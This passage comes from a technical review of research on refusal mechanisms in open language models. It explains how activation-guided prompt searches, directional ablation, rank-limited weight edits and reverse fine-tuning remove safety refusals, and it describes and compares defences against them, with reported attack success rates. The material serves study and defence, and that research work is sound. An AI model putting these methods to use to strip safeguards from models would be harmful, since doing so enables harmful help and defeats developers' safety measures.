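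These prompts transferred better than those from Subspace Rerouting. Prompts from the large model's better early-middle probes succeeded on 72% to 74% of requests for Llama and 49% to 50% for Qwen3Guard, compared with 66% and 27% for prompts from ordinary AutoDAN. Prompts from its first-layer probes did worse than AutoDAN's, at 32% to 43% and 4% to 5%. Part of the transfer comes from the starting prompt, which already worked on 34% of requests for Llama. Choosing the best of several probes after the fact also makes the method look better than it is. All of these targets had open weights, and evidence on commercial models comes from other work, including a related attack called IRIS.

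### What an internal target adds

The best-supported advantage of an activation-based objective is that scoring a prompt takes less compute, because the model can stop partway through each test. This saving appeared in experiments both with and without gradients. The probe version of Subspace Rerouting found a successful suffix within a few seconds to four minutes, while a single GCG attempt on the same models took 35 to 117 minutes.

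It is less clear that an activation-based objective gets more harmful help from models. The best evidence that it does comes from the Llama 3.2 models, where the probe version had success rates of 80% and 88%, compared with 0% and 6% for GCG, under a judge that looked at content. But Activation-Guided GCG gained at most four points over standard GCG on HarmBench, and probe-guided AutoDAN roughly matched the original on small models and did worse on the largest. The successful attacks may also have worked partly because they were new. Winninger and colleagues suggest that safety training has so far prepared models for attacks on their outputs but not on their activations, and developers could change that.

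These results also do not show that the searches work because refusal is low-rank. A linear probe that separates harmful from harmless requests gives the search a smooth score to follow, and would do so even if refusal used many directions. To test this, one could run the same search with the same computing power against a random direction, and against another direction that separates the two kinds of request but has no effect on refusal when ablated. If the refusal direction did no better than this second direction, it would be useful because it is easy to measure, not because it controls refusal.

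In Llama 2, ablating the refusal direction produced harmful answers to 62% of requests, while the best suffix aimed at the same direction did so for only 4%. A longer search would probably narrow that gap, but on current evidence, a refusal mechanism that is easy to remove by editing activations can still be hard to suppress with a prompt.

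## Experiments that undo preference training

Someone who holds a model's weights can change the model itself instead of searching for a prompt. Several research groups report reversing alignment in this way, but they use "reversing" for three different operations: subtracting a vector from the activations each time the model runs, editing a small part of the weights, and training the model further towards the answers that alignment training discouraged.

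All of these experiments can restore an unwanted behaviour without fully restoring the earlier model. For example, a chatbot that insults people again after an edit may still differ from its unaligned predecessor in how well it writes and what it refuses. The experiments differ in the access and computing power they need and in how much general ability the model loses.

### Subtracting the average change

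If DPO shifts activations by a nearly fixed vector, as Raina and colleagues argue, then removing the vector should remove most of what DPO did. They tested this on LLaMA-2-7B, which they had trained with DPO on OASST1 and Anthropic's HH while keeping the token embeddings fixed. They took the trained model's final activation for a prompt, shifted it backwards, and generated text from the result:

$$\tilde{h}(x) = h_{\text{DPO}}(x) - \lambda v^\star$$

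At $\lambda = 0$ this is the trained model, and larger values of $\lambda$ move it further back towards the base model. A language model graded the answers through G-Eval, Perspective API (an automated detector of abusive language) scored their toxicity, and a third measure tracked their agreement with the preferred answers. All the scores moved steadily towards those of the base model as $\lambda$ increased, and near $\lambda = 1$ the outputs were almost the same as before DPO. The results are shown only as curves, without numerical values, so it is hard to say how large the remaining difference was.

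They also ran the experiment in the opposite direction, adding a preference vector to the base model. Up to a moderate shift, grades rose and toxicity fell. With larger shifts, the answers overlapped less with reference answers and strayed from the prompt.

How impressive the backward result is depends on which vector they subtracted, and Raina and colleagues define $v^\star$ in two ways. In one place it is an average of differences between output embeddings. In another it is the average difference between the trained and base activations. With the second definition, part of the recovery is simple arithmetic, because for the prompts used to compute the average,

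$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(h_{\text{DPO}}(x_i) - v^\star\big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_0(x_i)$$

Subtracting the vector returns the average activation exactly to its old value whatever the training did, so only the variation between prompts can keep the behaviour different. Given the cosines of 0.92 to 0.96 described earlier, a prompt with a typical shift along $v^\star$ would still keep a remainder of about 29% to 43% of the vector's length. The experiment shows that this remainder has little effect on the scores, which is informative about DPO but much less striking than recovering the base model with a vector computed from the output embeddings alone.

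Subtracting a random vector of the same length would be a useful control, because any damage to the model could lower the grades. Such damage would be less likely, though, to restore the base model's level of toxicity.

The operation needs no training, but it needs white-box access while the model is running. It also needs the base model if $v^\star$ is the average change in activations. An attacker who has the base model already has a version without the preference training, so they gain little from the subtraction. None of the scores measure success on harmful requests, because an answer can be ruder or less like the preferred one without containing harmful help.

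### Evidence of wider internal change

In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) found changes that a single fixed vector would not explain. The paper shares four authors with the subtraction study. They compared instruction-tuned models from four families with their preference-trained versions, using prompts from LITMUS. This benchmark labels prompts as safe or unsafe and sorts them by concepts such as justice and war.

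Their main measure, torsion, concerns how the pattern of activations across a prompt's tokens turns between one layer and the next. For each layer, they subtract the average over tokens from every token's activation. They then compute the covariance matrix $M$ between that layer and the following one, and take the size of its antisymmetric part:

$$\tau = \left\lVert \frac{M - M^\top}{2} \right\rVert_F$$

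The subscript $F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $M$ has rows $(2, 3)$ and $(1, 4)$, the antisymmetric part has rows $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and $\tau = \sqrt{2}$. If $M$ is symmetric, $\tau = 0$.

| Model | Layer with the largest change | Change in torsion, safe prompts | Change in torsion, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.6 | 0.0059 | 0.0042 |
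| Tülu 3 8B | 30.1 | 0.0061 | 0.0042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3 | 0.0024 | 0.0016 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2 | 0.0078 | 0.0045 |

Torsion changed more on safe prompts than on unsafe ones in every family. One would expect the opposite if preference training had only added a refusal filter. The changes were also larger on average for concepts about values than for factual ones.

These results are compatible with a large shared shift, because torsion can't detect one. Adding the same vector to every token's activation at a layer also adds it to the average, so subtracting the average removes it. The two studies measure different parts of the change, and DPO could produce both a common shift and smaller adjustments that depend on the prompt.

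The adjustments in the table are very small, since torsion was already about 0.97 to 0.99 before the preference training. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this and that their evidence is correlational. Comparing a model with itself gave differences below 0.0001, which rules out numerical noise as the cause, but any extra training of similar length might have the same effect.

The paper attributes the different peak layers to architecture. However, Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same architecture and pretrained base, and their peaks are about ten layers apart. Llama's peak also varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of 13 layers. The post-training recipe may matter at least as much as the architecture.

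### Editing a few weights

Two studies from 2024 did much to establish the idea that alignment is a thin layer over an unchanged model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small, older text-completion model that was never a chat assistant. They trained it to avoid toxic language, not to refuse harmful requests.

They focused on the feed-forward network in each layer, whose output is a sum over thousands of units:

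$$\text{output}(h) = \sum_i \phi(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

Each unit has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. When the activation $h$ matches the key, the function $\phi$ is large, so the unit adds a large multiple of its value vector. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for value vectors pointing in a similar direction to the probe. Many of these promoted insults and swear words.

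They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Afterwards it wrote far fewer toxic continuations, but the toxic value vectors had hardly changed. Small changes to many units in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the activations away from the regions where the toxic keys respond, so the toxic value vectors were triggered less.

This explanation suggests that making those keys respond more strongly could undo the training. Lee and colleagues did this for seven of the model's roughly 98,000 units.

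| Version of GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| After DPO and the edit | 0.458 | 23.30 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The edit returned toxicity almost exactly to its original level but left perplexity where it was after DPO, so it did not restore the original model.

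Another reason to be careful about calling this a reversal is that making toxic units easier to trigger would probably make most models more toxic, including ones never trained with DPO. Applying the same edit to the original GPT-2 could test this. If its toxicity rose well above 0.453, the edit would be adding a new push towards toxicity that happens to offset the effect of DPO. Either way, the experiment supports Lee and colleagues' claim that DPO left the toxic units in place.

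Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied refusal in Llama 2 Chat. For each weight matrix, they estimated which output directions matter most when the model refuses harmful requests and which matter most when it follows ordinary instructions. They then removed directions that were important for refusal and perpendicular to those important for ordinary instructions.

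Changing fewer than 100 of a matrix's 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, removed most refusals. One such edit to a seven-billion-parameter model raised the attack success rate from zero to 71% on plain requests, and to over 90% when combined with a prompt attack or manipulated sampling. Average accuracy on six standard tasks stayed at 0.58. Removing only the most important refusal direction, without first separating it from what the model uses for ordinary tasks, cut accuracy to 0.38.

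The success rates count any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, so they may include evasive or useless answers. The accuracy scores show that the model could still do other tasks, but they don't measure whether its answers to harmful requests were useful.

Wei and colleagues' finding is also less extreme than the claim that refusal has a single direction. Their edit could change each of many matrices by up to rank 100, whereas the weight edit equivalent to directional ablation changes each matrix by rank one and uses the same direction in all of them. Llama 2 Chat had supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback, so we can't tell which stage of training produced the refusal that the edit removed.

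### High-rank updates with low-rank effects

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on harmful requests paired with refusals, letting every weight change. For most layers, the difference between the new and old weights had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. This is low for matrices with thousands of dimensions, but it means the weights changed along many more directions than one might expect if safety training only had to create one refusal direction.

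The same paper provides good evidence that most of those directions are unnecessary. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a correction that is the product of two narrow matrices, so its rank can't exceed a chosen limit. With a rank-one correction to each feed-forward matrix, Xue and Mirzasoleiman made the model about as safe as full training did, as judged by Llama Guard 3 on plain harmful requests, and it kept more of its reasoning ability. Changing the middle layers worked better than changing the late ones, which fits the experiments on refusal directions better than it fits Raina and colleagues' view that alignment is in the last few layers.

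The experiments didn't test jailbreaks. The rank-one model might refuse plain requests as often as the fully trained model but be easier to attack. If so, the extra directions in full training would help the model resist attacks.

A weight change with a high rank can still move activations along almost one direction. Suppose that training changes a layer's weight matrix by $\Delta W$. For an input $z$, the layer's output changes by $\Delta W z$, so the effect depends on the inputs as well as on the matrix. Writing $z$ as the average input $m$ plus a deviation $u$ gives

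$$\Delta W z = \Delta W m + \Delta W u$$

The term $\Delta W m$ is the same for every prompt. If the inputs are all close to their average, it usually dominates.

As an example, let $\Delta W$ be the three-by-three identity matrix, which has a stable rank of 3, the highest possible. Let the inputs for four prompts be $(10, 1, 0)$, $(10, -1, 0)$, $(10, 0, 1)$ and $(10, 0, -1)$. The identity matrix leaves vectors as they are, so the four changes in the output equal the inputs. Their squared lengths add up to 404, of which 400 lies along the first coordinate. The stable rank of the table of changes is therefore $404/400 = 1.01$.

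Depth can have a similar effect. Suppose each of 24 layers adds a change with length 1 along a shared direction and length 3 along an unrelated direction that varies with the layer and the prompt. In any one layer, only 10% of the squared length of the change lies along the shared direction. Over all the layers, the shared parts add up to 24, while the unrelated parts partly cancel and typically reach only $3\sqrt{24}$, or about 14.7, so about 73% of the squared length of the total lies along the shared direction. GPT-2 medium seems to be a real example, since Lee and colleagues found tiny changes spread over many units and a consistent shift in the activations.

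Refusal could also depend on one direction while the activations change along many others that have nothing to do with it.

Activation changes can therefore be low-rank even when the weight changes are high-rank, but subtracting a vector doesn't undo the weight changes. In the formula above, the subtraction cancels $\Delta W m$ and leaves $\Delta W u$. That remainder could be negligible on typical prompts and large on unusual ones, whose inputs lie far from the average.

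These measurements don't show how concentrated DPO's own weight changes are. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured stable rank after supervised training, while Mukherjee and colleagues, who found nearly full-rank changes after DPO, measured ordinary rank. Computing the stable rank of the weight changes from DPO on refusal data would provide the missing measurement.

### Training the model in the other direction

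Further training is the most general way to reverse alignment because it doesn't require knowing which part of the model produces refusals. It requires either the weights or access to a fine-tuning service. It takes more computing power than an edit, but much less than the original training.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six fine-tuning methods on four open chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. They first trained each model to answer harmful requests, then tried to restore the safety of two of them, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. To measure harm, they asked each model 1,900 unsafe questions and had three other language models vote on whether each answer was unsafe. On a sample, the agreement between these votes and human labels was 0.84.

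Four of the methods, including LoRA, were forms of supervised fine-tuning that train a small set of added weights. The others were DPO and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO). ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training on the preferred answer and uses no reference model. To make a preference method undo safety training, Zhang and colleagues swapped the labels so that the harmful answer became the preferred one.

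ORPO was the most effective method for removing safety, and the only one that clearly worked on Gemma 2, which resisted all the supervised methods. General ability mostly survived. The average score on four benchmarks was 74.7 before the training that removed safety, and ranged from 68.5 with LoRA to 75.7 with DPO afterwards.

DPO with swapped labels, the closest method here to running preference training backwards, did not do especially well. Zhang and colleagues rank it alongside LoRA in one comparison but call it largely ineffective in another that varied the amount of training data. They suggest that DPO makes refusals less likely without teaching the model what to write instead, while the supervised part of ORPO does teach it. As an illustration, they decoded Gemma 2's activations layer by layer on one harmful question. The middle and later layers still produced words of apology after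 LoRA training, but hesitant words after DPO and harmful content after ORPO. One question is weak evidence, but the explanation fits the DPO loss, which rewards only the gap between two answers.

DPO was generally the strongest method for restoring safety, except on models that LoRA or its close variant QLoRA had misaligned. Zhang and colleagues think DPO did better because ordinary safety data contain varied answers, which supervised training tends to imitate too literally. DPO also lowered general ability, noticeably so in Llama 3.1. Gemma 2 had mostly kept its safeguards after the attacks, but further safety training with three of the methods, including LoRA and ORPO, made it less safe.

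These experiments don't suggest that training in the opposite direction returns a model to an earlier state. The four original models had different strengths and weaknesses across categories of harm, but successful attacks made them similar to each other. Zhang and colleagues trace the shared pattern to the training data. If the attacks had only removed the models' safety training, the models might have kept more of their differences. Zhang and colleagues also put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of misalignment and repair with ORPO. The model's general ability slowly declined, each attack was less effective than the one before, and each repair left the model less safe than the previous repair had.

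Wei and colleagues provide more evidence that further training may bypass the refusal mechanism rather than delete it. Others had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, so Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this by freezing the weights that mattered most for safety. With the largest training set, the attack success rate was 94% without freezing and 89% with about two-thirds of the weights frozen. Freezing clearly helped only when the training set was very small. They infer that fine-tuning can build new routes around the existing mechanism.

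### Whether DPO makes reversal faster

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) predicts that a model trained with DPO will learn the opposite preferences faster than a model that never had DPO. The paper analyses a simple task in which the model reads a statement and answers "Yes" if the statement matches a certain persona and "No" if it doesn't. In the theory, training changes only the output embeddings.

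Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average final activations for the two kinds of statement. At the start of DPO, each "Yes" example pushes the difference between the two output embeddings along its own activation, and each "No" example pushes it the opposite way. With equal numbers of each, the combined step is proportional to $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. The step changes the gap between the average log-odds for the two kinds of statement in proportion to

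$$(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert^2$$

so doubling the distance between the averages makes the first step four times as effective. Im and Li call this distance preference distinguishability, and prove that the limit on how fast the weights change grows with it.

They then used DPO to train all of Llama-2-7B's weights and found that the two groups of activations moved further apart and became more compact. A second round of training with the labels reversed should therefore go faster, since the formula gives the same speed whichever answer is labeled correct. In their experiments, the loss did fall faster starting from the DPO-trained model than from the base model, for both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

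A model's loss can fall faster even when its preference takes longer to reverse. Each run normally uses its own starting model as the reference, so both begin with a loss of $\log 2$, even though the aligned model's preference must change much more to reverse. Suppose the aligned model favours the original answer by 4 in log-odds and the base model is indifferent. If training shifts the aligned model by 3 and the base model by 2 toward the other answer, the aligned model has the lower loss but still favours the original answer, while the base model now favours the other one.

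Im and Li also report that the early steps of reversed training on the HH dataset undid most of the alignment. This experiment is closer to practice, though the data cover general preferences about helpfulness and harm, not only refusals. Their explanation isn't specific to attacks, since a model that clearly separates harmful requests from harmless ones should quickly learn any rule about them, including the rule to refuse the harmful ones.

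### Losing refusal by accident

DPO can also weaken refusal when the developer is trying to strengthen it, as in the experiment by Razin and colleagues described earlier. This happens through an effect they call likelihood displacement, in which preferred answers become less probable even though the loss falls. The effect is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

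Both kinds occurred in Llama-3-8B when they trained it with DPO on one prompt at a time. Training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but mostly in favour of other spellings of "yes". Training it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never". The effect therefore doesn't require a large dataset, long answers or conflicting examples, which earlier work had blamed.

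In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues also added a supervised term to the loss to reward the preferred answer directly, but this worked less well than removing the pairs with similar answers.

In that experiment, DPO itself moved the model away from refusal, without any attack. This suggests that DPO does not always push a model towards refusal in a way that an attacker would then have to cancel.

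### Whether preference optimisation is the cause

Most of these experiments either isolate preference optimisation or measure refusal, but not both. Raina and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Im and Li compared models before and after DPO, measuring toxicity, graded preferences or agreement with statements. Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured answers to harmful requests, but they used finished chat models with a mixture of earlier training. Razin and colleagues did both, applying DPO to refusals and measuring refusal afterwards, but they studied how the training can fail, not how easily someone could reverse it when it succeeds.

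A better approach is to follow one model through training. OLMo-2-1B, which Labunets used to test the effect of repeated refusal openings, has public checkpoints from several stages. The checkpoint from just after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference optimisation, already has a working refusal direction, but ablating the direction has more effect on later checkpoints.

So preference optimisation is not necessary for a refusal direction, at least in this model. It might still strengthen one, which would explain why ablation has a larger effect in later checkpoints. But the effect could also be larger simply because later checkpoints refuse more often before ablation. Suppose an early checkpoint refuses 60% of harmful requests and a later one refuses 95%, and ablation brings both down to 20%. The drop is 40 points in the early checkpoint and 75 in the later one, even though the ablated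 models refuse equally often.

The released checkpoints can't separate these explanations, because the stages differ in data as well as method, as they do in Olmo 3.

Separating the effect of the preference loss from other causes would take several training runs from the same supervised checkpoint. One run could use DPO on pairs of refusals and harmful answers, and another could use supervised training on the same refusals for the same number of steps. If both models refused equally often, researchers could compare how much refusal each lost under ablation and how much reversed training each needed before it complied. A clear difference would suggest that the preference loss contributes to the fragility. If there were no difference, the fragility would more likely come from the refusal data or from how the pretrained model already represented harmful requests.

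## Experiments with defences

Researchers have tried four kinds of defence for models that stop refusing when one direction is removed from their activations: training the model to refuse without that direction, strengthening the signal along it, spreading refusal over more directions, and changing the representations that refusal depends on. They usually tested these defences on open models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The defended models nearly always refused more often under the attacks the researchers chose, so how much these results show depends heavily on the choice of attacks.

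### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can score well against existing attacks just because it is new. Suppose someone has 100 prompts that jailbreak a model, and the developer then fine-tunes the model slightly. Many of the prompts may stop working because they were fitted to the old weights, but a new search might soon find 100 more.

An adaptive evaluation gives the attacker that second chance. The attacker knows how the defence works and can design an attack around it. If $A$ is the set of attacks that the evaluator allows and $\theta'$ is the defended model, the quantity of interest is

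$$\text{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}} = \max_{a \in A}\ \text{ASR}(a, \theta')$$

A test on a fixed list of prompts measures the defence against only one attack $a$, which the evaluator chose before the defence existed. Running GCG again on the defended model adapts the attack only partially, because the search uses the new gradients but keeps its old objective.

The obvious way for an attacker to adapt to a defence built around a refusal direction is to recompute the direction. Suppose a model refuses when the two coordinates of an activation add up to more than 4. Harmless requests give $(0, 0)$ and harmful ones give $(6, 0)$, so ablating the first axis stops the refusals. After defensive training, harmful requests give $(6, 5)$. Ablating the first axis now leaves $(0, 5)$, and the model still refuses. But the difference of means has moved to $(6, 5)$, and ablating that direction leaves $(0, 0)$,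 so the model no longer refuses.

### Training with the refusal direction suppressed

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) based the defence in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* on the claim that jailbreaks work by suppressing the model's refusal direction. They attacked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten templates, and kept the prompts that succeeded. On average, all four attacks moved activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reran these prompts while holding the projection on that direction at its average for the unaltered harmful requests, attack success fell sharply.

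The suffix experiment by Arditi and colleagues left open whether a lower projection onto the refusal direction causes a model to comply. This result suggests that it does, for several quite different attacks, but it isn't conclusive. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it could block an attack that worked in some other way.

Yu and colleagues also argue that ablation approximates the worst possible change to a model's activations. Their evidence is that the refusal direction usually did more damage than 99 random directions, at least when they took it from the last few layers. This is a weak test, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any given direction. All 99 would probably have little overlap with the most damaging directions. A direction found by gradient search would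 have been a better comparison.

Their training method pairs harmful requests with refusals and removes the refusal direction from the model's activations with probability $p$. It also trains on ordinary requests with helpful answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x;\ \text{ablated})\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

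The first term falls only if the model learns to produce the refusal from other information. The direction shifts as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recompute it every four training steps. Their method needs about 1.5 forward passes for each one in ordinary fine-tuning, whereas a defence that runs GCG during training needs more than 2,500. After training, the model runs without ablation.

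The table gives attack success rates on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three judges that assess content. "Refusal training" means training on the same data without the ablation.

| Model | Version | GCG | PAIR | Direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| | Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| | With ablation | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |
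| Mistral 7B | Original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
| | Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| | With ablation | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% |
| | Refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% |
| | With ablation | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% |

More refusal data did little against GCG, so most of the improvement there comes from suppressing the direction. But Yu and colleagues' method is not clearly better than other defences against prompt attacks. On Llama 3, a method that perturbs token embeddings during training held GCG's success rate to 11.8%, and one that perturbs activations held it to 9.1%. Ablation succeeded much more often against these two defences (36.5% and 45.0%) than against Yu and colleagues' method, but it is the only attack they trained against directly.

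The side effects were small. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.7 points. Mistral answered 88.4% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest, down from 92.4%, and the other two models' rates barely changed. The training data included 150 other XSTest requests, so needless refusals could be more common on requests of a different kind.

Some of the GCG prompts that still worked against the defended Llama model made it answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones.

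#### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, use a similar idea but choose one direction from the original model and keep it fixed. During training, they remove the component along this direction from randomly selected activations. They select each layer with probability one half, then each token within a selected layer with the same probability, so they select a given activation about a quarter of the time.

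The DeepRefusal method also trains the model on answers that start with harmful text and then turn into a refusal. This training is meant to stop prefilling, in which an attacker writes a compliant opening to the answer and lets the model continue.

They report the following attack success rates, before and after the defence. The last two columns distinguish between ablating the original model's direction and ablating one computed on the defended model. For Mistral, which had little refusal training, they took the direction from a version they had trained to refuse.

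| Model | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefilling | Old direction ablated | New direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.1 → 0.2% | 24 → 2% | 86.8 → 0.4% | 92.5 → 0.4% | 92.5 → 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.0 → 0.0% | 34 → 6% | 30.1 → 0.0% | 90.4 → 0.0% | 90.4 → 36.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 89.6 → 0.0% | 46 → 0% | 17.5 → 0.0% | 78.9 → 1.3% | 78.9 → 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.5 → 73.5% | 82 → 8% | 95.8 → 0.2% | 94.8 → 0.0% | – |

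Llama 2 behaves rather like the two-coordinate example. All of its refusals survived ablation of the old direction, but ablating a recomputed one still defeated more than a third of them. On Llama 3, recomputing the direction didn't help the attacker. Xie and colleagues also tried three other ways to construct a direction on Llama 3, including the methods of Wollschläger and colleagues, and none succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. These are the most thorough adaptive tests of ablation among the defences here. The prompt attacks are less adaptive, and CodeAttack still usually defeats Mistral.

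Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributes to Llama 3.

| Training on Llama 3 8B | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefilling | New direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful openings only | 46.7% | 50% | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Ablation only | 5.2% | 50% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

A model can thus become immune to ablation but remain easy to jailbreak by other means. Training with ablation did not change the success rate of prefilling, and on its own it left GCG's at 50%, twice the rate on the original model. This is hard to reconcile with the view that all these attacks work simply by suppressing one direction, or with Yu and colleagues' finding that training with ablation halved GCG's success rate on the same model.

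The two groups disagree more sharply about whether to update the direction during training. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it, as Yu and colleagues do, ablation still jailbroke Llama 3 on 75.8% of requests. Yu and colleagues report 10.4%. Xie and colleagues say that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal.

Another likely reason is that the attacks differed. On the undefended model, ablation succeeded on 92.5% of requests in Xie and colleagues' test but only 53.3% in Yu and colleagues'. Xie and colleagues searched for the single most effective direction, while Yu and colleagues ablated each layer's own difference of means. The 10.4% may partly reflect a weaker attack, although the judges and requests also differed.

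DeepRefusal barely changed Llama 3's MMLU score but lowered its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, from 6.89 to 5.94. Refusal training without ablation had already lowered it to 6.27. The defended model also refused 29% of 200 harmless borderline requests, compared with 20% after training on harmful openings alone. Raising the ablation probability to one increased needless refusals to 49.5%. This may be because the model, unable to rely on its best signal of harm, learns to refuse on weaker ones.

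### Strengthening the refusal signal

Adding a refusal direction instead of removing it should make a model safer, but a fixed addition affects harmless requests too. The defences in this group differ mainly in how they try to avoid that.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, do it with a permanent edit to the weights, called Rank-One Safety Injection. They compute a difference of means $\hat{s}$ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They then change every matrix $W$ that writes into the running total of activations:

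$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^\top$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For an input $z$, the edit adds $\alpha\,(\bar{w}\cdot z)\,\hat{s}$ to the output, where $\bar{w}\cdot z$ is the average entry of the original output $Wz$. If that output is $(1, 2, 3)$, the average is 2, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the edit adds one unit along $\hat{s}$. If it is $(-1, -2, -3)$, the edit adds one unit in the opposite direction, away from refusal.

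This formula does not detect harm. The edit has to work by pushing the model towards refusal on typical inputs, and it relies on the model's existing ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as does the constant shift in log-odds discussed earlier.

The defence worked well on average across the nine aligned models that Abu Shairah and colleagues tested, and the gains were largest where refusal had been weak. Yi 6B's refusals of plainly harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, attack success fell from 90.7% to 36.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 14.8% to 1.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Benchmark scores mostly changed by less than a point or two. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, answered 91.4% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, down from 98.6%. Few of these instructions sound dangerous, so they are a lenient test for needless refusals.

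The jailbreak tests used benchmark prompts and included no attack designed around the edit. Even these prompts can succeed against a model that refuses plain harmful requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues also edited four Dolphin models, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety rules. In the version based on Llama 3.1 8B, the edit raised the rate of safe responses to plain harmful requests from 65.8% to 100%, but lowered the success rate of DAN-type role-play jailbreaks only from 90.3% to 82.3%.

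To find a useful direction in the Dolphin models, Abu Shairah and colleagues first had to give them a system prompt telling them to refuse. Without this prompt, the edit made three of the four models less safe on plain requests. The researchers infer that the models kept some hidden capacity for refusal, which the prompt brought out.

#### Steering that depends on the prompt

AlphaSteer, from Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, makes the added vector depend on the activation. At selected layers it replaces $h$ with

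$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength and $\Delta$ is a matrix fitted so that $\Delta h$ is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction $r$ for malicious ones. The method achieves the first condition by keeping only the directions in which harmless activations hardly vary from zero. These form an approximate null space, the set of directions that a matrix ignores.

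Suppose harmless activations are all multiples of $(1, 0)$ and a malicious one is $(3, 2)$. Discarding the first coordinate turns every harmless activation into $(0, 0)$ and the malicious one into $(0, 2)$. The method needs a matrix that turns $(0, 2)$ into $r$. Any matrix turns $(0, 0)$ into zero, so the method leaves the harmless activations unchanged.

Because every malicious example has the same target, Sheng and colleagues' solution for $\Delta$ has rank one, so $\Delta h = (c\cdot h)\,r$ for some fixed vector $c$. The number $c \cdot h$ acts as a linear probe for malicious prompts, and AlphaSteer adds the refusal direction $r$ in proportion to it. This design is sensible, but it makes the defence depend on a linear probe, and Winninger and colleagues found suffixes that make such probes misclassify harmful requests.

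Sheng and colleagues compared the method with adding $r$ to every prompt. The refusal rates below are averages over seven jailbreak methods, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Version | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 48% | 92.4% | 81% |
| | Fixed vector | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| | AlphaSteer | 92% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 21% | 97.2% | 96% |
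| | Fixed vector | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 25% | 82.0% | 79% |
| | Fixed vector | 99% | 6.0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98% | 79.2% | 79% |

Applying the fixed vector equally strongly to every prompt stopped nearly all the jailbreaks but made the models close to useless. AlphaSteer kept most of the protection and left the models almost as useful as before. With a rival method that adds the vector only when a prompt resembles known malicious ones, all three models scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks, apparently because the method misclassified mathematics questions as malicious.

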